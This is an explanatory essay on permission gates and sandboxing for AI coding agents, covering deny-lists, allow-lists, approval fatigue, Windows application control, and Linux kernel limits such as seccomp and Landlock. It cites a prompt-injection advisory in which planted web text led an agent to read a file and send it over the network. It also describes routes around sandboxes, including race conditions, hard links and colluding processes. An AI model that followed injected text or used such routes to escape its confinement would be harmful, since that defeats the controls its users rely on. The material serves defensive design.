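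*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns software makers against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, since people may approve out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. This matters for the fast path because many agents offer to remember an approval, and a rule that a tired person creates with one click then exempts every later match from review.

People can do much better than 13.6%. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately blocked roughly 60% of those seven, judging from the figures Yan gives for another group. Much of the gap between this result and Anthropic's is probably because everyday actions are easy to understand and because people learn to expect trouble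 when more than a third of requests are unauthorized.

The fast path might make people more careful by leaving them fewer prompts to read. Anthropic's finding that testers got worse as prompts piled up supports this, but Yan's results don't. In Yan's study, people who wrote rules in advance saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who saw every prompt. The two groups' tasks differed in several ways, so this doesn't show that fewer prompts made anyone careless, but we can't assume that a fast path will make people review the remaining prompts more carefully.

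### Where deny-lists still help

Deny-lists are still useful against accidents. A rule against wiping the home directory has almost no overhead, acts instantly, and spares a tired user a prompt they might approve. In the example, putting the deny-list in front of a slow check that catches half of what reaches it reduces the accidents that get through from 2.5 to 0.5.

Deny-lists also work as alarms. A rule can notify someone instead of blocking the command. It can then be broader than a blocking rule, because a false match leads to a glance at a log rather than an interruption. This requires someone to log and review the agent's actions, and only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

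A deny-list can also block an approved program after researchers find a flaw in it. Users may need to stop running the program that day, long before its maker has a fixed version. Microsoft maintains one list of faulty drivers, which are programs that control hardware, and another of legitimate Windows programs that attackers use to get around application control. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using both in addition to an allow-list.

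Such a list has a much easier task than a deny-list working alone. Let *A* be the set of commands that the allow-list permits, and as before let *W* be the commands that produce the unwanted effect and *D* those that the deny-list refuses. The unwanted commands that run without review are then those in

(*W* ∩ *A*) \ *D*,

which means that *D* has to cover only the harmful commands that are also on the allow-list. The administrator wrote that list and can read through it, though a broad rule may still admit more than its author realised.

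Adding an allow-list that admits only signed drivers stops an adversary from evading a deny-list of fingerprints by altering a blocked driver. The alteration changes the driver's fingerprint, so it no longer matches the deny-list, but it also breaks the publisher's signature, so the driver doesn't match the allow-list and doesn't run.

Explicit denials also suit a closed set of actions, where someone has defined every possible action and given each a single name. Cloud services are the main example. A customer's programs create, read and delete things on the provider's machines by sending requests, each of which names one of the provider's actions. In Amazon's AWS, an administrator can deny an action to everyone. Users can't get around the denial by renaming the action or disguising its spelling, because the provider wouldn't recognise the result.

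Even when a system has a finite list of named actions, denying one can leave other ways to cause the same damage. For example, denying the action that deletes a storage container doesn't stop someone from deleting every file in it. Providers also add new actions, which an old denial may not cover. AWS refuses any action that no rule permits, so a new action that an administrator forgets normally stays unavailable.

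### Why a denial should override a permission

When a command matches both the allow-list and the deny-list, Claude Code gives priority to the denial, as do Gemini CLI's settings for permitted and blocked shell commands. A user can therefore permit `git` and still block `git push`. If the permission took priority, the block would have no effect, since every `git push` is also a `git` command.

People mostly write broad permissions for convenience and add denials as exceptions, so giving denials priority respects their intention. It also limits the damage from a mistake. A denial that is too broad stops some work and someone complains, but if permissions took priority, one that is too broad could cancel a safeguard without anyone noticing. This is the argument for fail-safe defaults, applied to a conflict between rules.

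Giving denials priority also makes a set of rules easier to manage. If the strictest matching rule always applies, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and adding a denial can never permit anything new. A company can publish a list of denials and know that no employee's rule will override them. If the first or last matching rule applies instead, someone has to read the whole list to know what any one rule does.

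The drawback is that nobody can make an exception to a denial. A user who denies every `git push` can't permit pushes to one harmless test server, however precisely they write the permission. They have to narrow the denial instead so that it describes every server except that one, which is easy to get wrong.

Denying an action automatically can also spare a tired person from having to decide whether to approve it. In Yan's study, people who wrote their own rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 actions that went ahead despite exceeding the user's request, users approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule would have stopped any of the 133 that it covered, but it would also have stopped legitimate actions of the same type, which is presumably why people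 avoided it.

Anthropic has added denials of this sort to auto mode for actions such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. It intends the classifier never to approve these actions, even if the user asks for them. Users who want such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, which takes more thought than clicking a button.

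## How do allow-lists fail, and what has to stand beneath them?

An allow-list stops only commands that nobody approved. If an approved program can do more than its approver realised, a harmful command that uses that program runs without review.

Like a deny-list, an allow-list can fail because of a single mistake, since one entry that is too broad can let a harmful command through. If mistakes are independent, even an author who gets 99 rules in 100 right will probably make at least one of 200 too broad.

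Someone can find such a rule by reading through the list, but only if they know what each permitted program can do.

### Trusted programs that run untrusted code

On Windows, an organisation can use App Control for Business, formerly Windows Defender Application Control, to let only trusted programs run. Few administrators list every component of Windows, and many policies instead trust anything Microsoft has signed. According to *Signed, Trusted, Abused*, a blog post from a company that sells tools for App Control, that covers hundreds of programs, some of which will run any code a user gives them.

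Microsoft therefore publishes "recommended block rules", a deny-list to use alongside the allow-list. It includes shells, debuggers and script hosts (programs that run scripts). According to BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022), Microsoft compiled the list with help from outside security researchers and advises blocking every listed program that an organisation doesn't specifically need. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Microsoft recommended block rules* (2019) had already urged administrators to test and apply the list.

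The entries are there for two reasons. Bergson's *Application Control for Business, Schema Definition* lists BGInfo, a small utility whose older versions had a flaw that the latest version fixes, so blocking the old versions is enough. It also lists PowerShell and a build tool, which attackers can use to get around App Control even though neither is faulty. No update will fix a program whose purpose is to run other people's code, so an organisation has to block it or accept the risk.

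App Control can also permit programs that no rule matches. It first checks whether a designated installer put the program on the machine, then falls back on the program's reputation in Microsoft's data, according to Microsoft's *Essential Eight application control*. Both checks are optional. Each saves a lot of list-writing, but security then also depends on the installer or the reputation data being trustworthy. The block rules include old versions of one such installer, which had a flaw that let attackers get around the allow-list.

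Renaming a blocked program doesn't evade the block rules, because each rule checks the original file name that the program's maker stored inside the file. Anyone can edit that stored name with a free tool, but the edit breaks Microsoft's signature, so the allow-list refuses the file. This protection disappears if the allow-list also permits anything in a folder that users can write to.

Compatibility also limits the block rules. Smart App Control, a version of the feature, is off by default on company-managed machines. It enforces the rules "with a few exceptions for compatibility considerations", according to Microsoft's *Application Control for Windows*, so Microsoft permits some of the programs it advises others to block, because blocking them would break software that people use. Australia's scheme for rating organisations' defences requires the block rules only at the upper two of its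 three levels, so an organisation at the lowest level can meet the allow-list requirement and still leave these programs available.

AppLocker, an older Windows feature, has a similar gap. It decides whether a program may start but doesn't control what the program does next, so a permitted program may be able to launch child processes that the rules would have blocked. Microsoft's *Security considerations for AppLocker* tells administrators to examine each application thoroughly before allowing it. This is sensible advice, but few organisations could follow it for several hundred applications.

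### How a narrow list becomes a broad one

Most application-control projects begin in audit mode, in which Windows logs what it would have blocked but lets it run. Administrators use the log to adjust the rules and remove unwanted blocks, repeating this until they're satisfied with what remains. Like users' complaints, the log shows missing permissions but not overly broad ones. Australia's upper two levels require organisations to check their rules at least once a year, which is one way to find the broad ones.

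Pressure from the rest of the organisation can cause an allow-list to be abandoned. Kim and Tom, who write for the company behind *Signed, Trusted, Abused*, say many projects start well but disrupt the business, lose its trust and are quietly abandoned. They sell the remedy and don't count the failed projects, but the pattern is plausible. XStream's change of default similarly broke other people's software, and Atlassian responded by leaving the allow-list off.

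Software makers can get their own lists wrong too. OSV's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-55284, reports that Claude Code's default list of safe commands was so broad that the agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's confirmation. To exploit this reliably, an attacker first had to get text into the model's context, for example by planting an instruction in a web page or a stranger's project. Anthropic fixed the fault and forced users of old versions to update. A default list reaches every user and attracts outside researchers, one of whom reported this fault, but the rules that users add themselves rarely get that much attention.

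A gate can also check the wrong thing against a sound list. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reviews five advisories from mid-October 2026 about coding agents and a toolkit for building them, and finds a common pattern. The software checked one thing to decide whether it could act without asking, then ran something else.

### Starting a program without a shell

Leaving out the shell is one way to make the command that runs match the one that was checked. A program can start another program directly through the operating system, passing the file's path and each argument separately. Most programming languages have a function for this.

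Suppose a website runs `date -r` on a file name typed by the visitor, to show when the file last changed. If the site pastes the name into a command string and hands it to a shell, the shell interprets everything the visitor typed, and a semicolon would start a second command. If the site instead supplies a list of three items, `/usr/bin/date`, `-r` and the visitor's text, no shell reads them. The semicolon is treated as part of the file name, and `date` reports that no such file exists.

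A gate for such a list checks the same words the program will receive, with no variables or nested commands left to expand. Its rules still have to account for how the program interprets those words. If the site expected a time format and passed the visitor's text as a separate argument, a visitor could send `-u`, and `date` would treat it as an option. Many programs accept two hyphens as a marker that no more options follow, which solves this if the site's programmer remembers to include it.

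Argument lists help less on Windows. A Windows program normally receives its arguments as one string and splits the string itself, so the launching program has to add quotation marks that match the receiving program's parsing rules. Both programs must therefore interpret the same text in the same way, and shell filters failed because the filter and the shell did not.

An argument list also gives little protection if the program it starts is a shell or another interpreter. Many agents start a shell because models write shell lines that connect several programs. Their makers could offer a separate tool for each common task, such as searching files or running the tests, and start each tool from a fixed argument list. The agent would lose some flexibility, and the tests could still start any program.

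### Four limits the kernel can set

A program can calculate freely in its own memory, but to open a file, contact another machine or start a process, it normally has to make a request to the kernel, called a system call. Limits on system calls apply regardless of how a command was spelled or whether there was a command at all. Sudo's noexec setting on Linux is one such limit, but it only covers starting programs.

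| Mechanism | What it restricts | What a child process gets |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Access to files and other processes, according to the user ID, and administrator's powers | The same user ID, unless it runs a set-user-ID program |
| Seccomp | Which system calls a process may make, and with which numbers as arguments | All its parent's filters, which it can't remove |
| Landlock | Which files and directories a process may read, change or run, and on newer kernels which network ports it may use for TCP, a common way of connecting | All its parent's restrictions, which it can add to but can't lift |
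| Mandatory access control | Whatever the administrator's policy denies to that kind of process | Usually its parent's restrictions, though the policy can assign others when a particular program starts |

A separate account is the oldest of these and often the simplest. Each file has an owner and permissions that determine who may read, change or run it. An agent running under its own account can't open the developer's private files unless the developer has made them readable to others. Running the agent under the developer's account and removing read permission from those files doesn't work, because a process with the owner's user ID can restore the permission. Set-user-ID programs such as sudo run with their owner's privileges instead of inheriting the caller's, so an account meant to confine an agent shouldn't have sudo rights.

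Seccomp is a Linux feature that lets a process install a filter on its own system calls. The filter can check which call the process is making and the numbers it passes. When a process opens a file, one of those numbers is the memory address of the file's name, but the filter can't read the name stored there. Seccomp can therefore stop a process from opening any more files, but it can't protect one particular file by name.

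Landlock, part of Linux since 2021, covers that case. Without involving an administrator, a process lists the kinds of access it wants to control and the directories where it will still need them, and the kernel refuses those kinds of access everywhere else. Both Landlock and seccomp require an unprivileged process to permanently give up the ability to gain privileges from set-user-ID programs. Otherwise, a user could run a privileged program inside a sandbox designed to make it malfunction.

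Under mandatory access control, the administrator's policy applies even to a file's owner. With ordinary permissions, a user or any program the user runs can make the user's private files readable to everyone. On Linux, SELinux labels every process and file and checks a policy for which labels may interact, while AppArmor gives each confined program a profile of the paths it may use. These systems offer the finest control of the four, but someone has to write the policy.

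### What was the "date" filter for?

Suppose the administrator blocked `date` because it can also set the clock. The exam system stamps each submission with the machine's time, so a candidate who turned the clock back could hand work in late.

Linux has only a few system calls that set the clock, and it blocks them for any process without a specific administrator privilege. Ordinary accounts don't have that privilege, so if candidates use them, `date -u` works but setting the clock fails, whether they try it with `date`, a copy called `today` or a Python script. The administrator can then delete the filter, which also blocked harmless commands such as `echo save the date`.

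KodeKloud's *Certified Kubernetes Security Specialist (CKS)* training notes show `date` failing to set the clock inside a Docker container, a group of processes that has its own view of the file system but shares the machine's kernel. The notes attribute this to Docker's seccomp filter. But according to Docker, the kernel also checks for permission to set the clock, which containers don't normally have. Either the filter or the permission check would have been enough to block the change, so the error message alone doesn't show which one did.

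If the administrator instead wanted to hide the time from candidates, the kernel offers much less protection. On most Linux machines, programs read the clock from memory that the kernel shares with every process. This doesn't require a system call, so seccomp has no call to block.

A file is easier to protect. Suppose a home directory contains a folder called `work`, which an agent needs, and a file called `answers`, which it must not read. A small launcher program can arrange this with Landlock:

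1. The launcher tells the kernel which kinds of access to control, such as reading, writing and running files.
2. It permits reading and running under `/usr`, where most programs are, and reading and writing under `work`. A real agent would need a few more places.
3. It gives up the chance of gaining extra powers and applies the rules to itself.
4. It execs the agent, which keeps the rules and passes them on to every program it starts.

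None of these rules includes `answers`. The kernel blocks attempts to open it because no rule permits reading there, whether the attempt comes from a pager, a build tool or a newly written program.

The agent can still read `answers` in some cases. If the launcher already had the file open and didn't close it, the agent can keep reading it. Landlock bases access on the path a process uses to reach a file, so the agent could also read `answers` through an existing hard link inside `work`. Account permissions and SELinux labels don't have the hard-link gap, because they belong to the file itself and apply under all its names.

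The more common problem is a secret file inside the project folder. Landlock can only grant access, so it can't allow everything in `work` except one file. The developer has to move the secret out of the folder, or make another account the file's owner and remove the agent's permission to read it. In the second case, the agent may still be able to delete or rename the file, because Linux normally checks the folder's permissions for that.

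### The gap between check and use

Before Linux had these features, researchers built sandboxes by intercepting system calls. The first version of Janus, from the 1990s, was a response to web browsers opening documents in a separate viewer program. MIT's *System call interposition* (2025) explains that a PostScript document could make the viewer read and write other files or start processes.

Janus paused each sensitive call, passed its details to a monitor outside the kernel, and let the call continue if the monitor's policy permitted it. It applied the same policy to any child processes the program started. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes what went wrong over several redesigns.

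Most of the problems came from changes made between the check and the action. In this example, the policy lets a program open a harmless file but not `answers`, and `notes` is a symbolic link to the harmless file.

1. The program asks to open `notes`.
2. The monitor follows the link, finds the harmless file and approves.
3. A second process replaces the link with one that leads to `answers`.
4. The kernel follows the new link and opens `answers`.

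The monitor's decision was correct when it checked the path. Reducing the path to canonical form first doesn't help, because the second process can change part of the canonical path too. Garfinkel's team considered forbidding the program to create links to protected files, but existing links would still work. If the program couldn't create or rename any link, it could still rename directories that contained links. Refusing to open links didn't catch links in the middle of a path.

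This kind of gap is also common outside sandboxes. *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems* (Wei and Pu, 2005) lists 224 pairs of file-system calls that an attacker might exploit by making a change between the first call and the second. Wei and Pu also found new vulnerabilities of this type in widely used programs, including a text editor.

The monitor's records could also differ from the kernel's actual state. In one case, Janus let a program accept connections on a certain port with one network protocol but not another. The monitor recorded which protocol each connection used, but the record became wrong when the program duplicated one connection under another's number. Experienced Unix programmers wrote that code and several other people reviewed it, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite years later. The fix was to query the kernel instead of relying on a separate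 record. Garfinkel advises designers to avoid duplicating the kernel's records or logic, and the monitor shrank by several hundred lines when the team let the kernel work out canonical paths.

Four years later, Watson attacked three such systems in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*. A wrapper is code that runs inside the kernel and checks a system call before the kernel carries it out. The wrapper copies a file name from the program's memory to check it, and the kernel later copies the name again to use it. Another process or thread that shares the memory can change the name between the two copies.

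Watson attacked some of the 23 wrappers supplied with one of the systems, inspected the code of the rest, and found at least one weakness in 16 of them. The gap typically lasted 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or about 2 to 5 microseconds on the test machine. For a test version of sudo that recorded the commands users ran, it lasted over 430,000 cycles, or about 0.13 milliseconds. Every attack Watson tried across the three systems eventually succeeded, so the shorter gaps gave no real protection. In the attack on sudo, the log showed different commands from the ones that ran. Sudo's current intercept feature has the same race condition.

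Watson describes three wrappers without this weakness. They relied only on the system call number or on the kernel's own record of the process's privileges, which other processes couldn't change. Seccomp is similarly restricted. Its inability to read file names protects it, because a filter that read them from the program's memory would be open to the same attack.

Designers tried to repair the wrappers by locking the memory during each call or copying the arguments somewhere safer. Watson found flaws in several of these repairs, and locking memory can also break legitimate programs that are using it for something else. The better remedy is to put the check inside the kernel, at the point where the kernel has found the object and can keep it from changing. SELinux, Landlock and AppArmor all do this through the same Linux framework. Watson warns that such frameworks don't eliminate timing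 mistakes, though they give programmers the means to avoid them.

*Some Musings on Common (eBPF) Linux Tracing Bugs* (Dileo, 2021) repeats the lesson for newer Linux tools that watch system calls, describing an insecure coding pattern in them. Other researchers were presenting race conditions in the same kind of tool at the time.

### Why Docker's system-call filter is an allow-list

Docker uses an allow-list for the system calls that containers make, although a deny-list of dangerous calls might seem practical. Linux has a little over 300 system calls, far fewer than the number of programs on a machine, and its developers publish them all. Docker's seccomp filter refuses calls with an error by default and allows only those on its list, some of them only with particular arguments.

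Docker's filter blocks each new Linux system call until someone permits it, as AWS does with new actions. The filter has also helped against flaws that nobody knew about when Docker wrote it. Datadog Security Labs' *Container security fundamentals part 6* gives the example of CVE-2022-0185, a 2022 kernel vulnerability whose exploit relied on a system call the filter already blocked.

Docker's default seccomp profile is a broad allow-list. Docker describes it as "moderately protective" and says it blocks around 44 system calls, though its own table of significant blocked calls now has 55 rows. The list has to be broad because nearly any program should run in a container without changes.

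Some of those permissions turned out to be too broad. Docker now blocks three calls for fast input and output because programs could exploit flaws in them to break out of a container. It can't block the call that opens a network connection because too many programs use it, so it blocks two types of connection instead. One of those types gave access to a kernel flaw that researchers reported in 2026.

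On some older types of processor, a program can reach the same network functions through a second, combined call, which Docker denies to keep programs from avoiding the restriction. A kernel function can have two names, just as a program can, but users can't add more, so Docker's developers may be able to find them all.

### What enforcement costs

The kernel enforces its limits regardless of why a program made a request, and a refusal can break the program. Some programs retry a refused call forever. Garfinkel found a worse case in programs that start with the administrator's powers and then give them up. If a sandbox refuses the call that gives them up, and the program doesn't check whether the call succeeded, the program keeps running with full powers. Several common FreeBSD network services behaved like this. Garfinkel recommends stopping the program if a sandbox has to refuse such a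 call.

Giving a program its own copy of something is often safer than refusing it access. A container does this with files, so a program that needs to change a system setting can change the container's copy without affecting the original.

According to Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues*, some script hosts block code or run it with fewer privileges even when App Control is in audit mode, which is meant for trial runs, and the logs can contain false reports of blocked files. An administrator who believes those reports may add permissions that nobody needs.

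People tend to switch off a sandbox when it gets in the way. In Docker, a single command-line option starts a container without the seccomp filter. Docker recommends keeping the default, but a developer whose debugging tool won't run may disable the filter rather than find and allow the one system call the tool needs.

Configuration errors are harder to notice, because everything keeps working. Varonis' *Copy-Paste Pitfalls* (2025) reports a typo in a block list that Microsoft suggested for AppLocker. One rule stopped at version number 65355 instead of 65535, the maximum for one part of a Windows version number, so it missed the top 180 values. Few genuine programs have version numbers that high, so ordinary use was unlikely to expose the mistake. Similarly, programs that use Landlock often run unrestricted on kernels too old to support it, so the same program may be confined on one machine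 but not on another.

All four mechanisms also depend on the kernel being sound. A process that exploits a kernel flaw can escape its account, filters and labels all at once. Seccomp reduces this risk by making less of the kernel's code reachable. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel, which adds another barrier, but it uses more memory and the software that runs it can also have flaws.

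Sandboxed processes can also cause harm through each other. Garfinkel describes two processes, one with access to private data but not the network, and the other with access to the network but not the data. If they can exchange open files or messages, the first can pass the data to the second while each stays within its own rules. A process outside the sandbox may also help cause harm by acting as Hardy's confused deputy. For instance, a service that sets the clock on request has a power that the candidate's account lacks, so the outcome depends on whose requests it accepts.

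Harm is hardest to prevent when it uses access the task requires. An agent that repairs a program must be able to change its source files, so it can also delete them or add a fault. Landlock cannot block bad edits while allowing good ones, because both are writes to the same files. An agent that installs software needs network access, which may also let it send out any data it can read.

Developers can narrow the agent's access, for example by letting it work on a copy and reviewing its changes before merging them. They can also keep backups that the agent's account can't access. If the tests need a database password, the agent running them can usually find it, but developers can run the tests against a separate database with its own password and nothing valuable in it.
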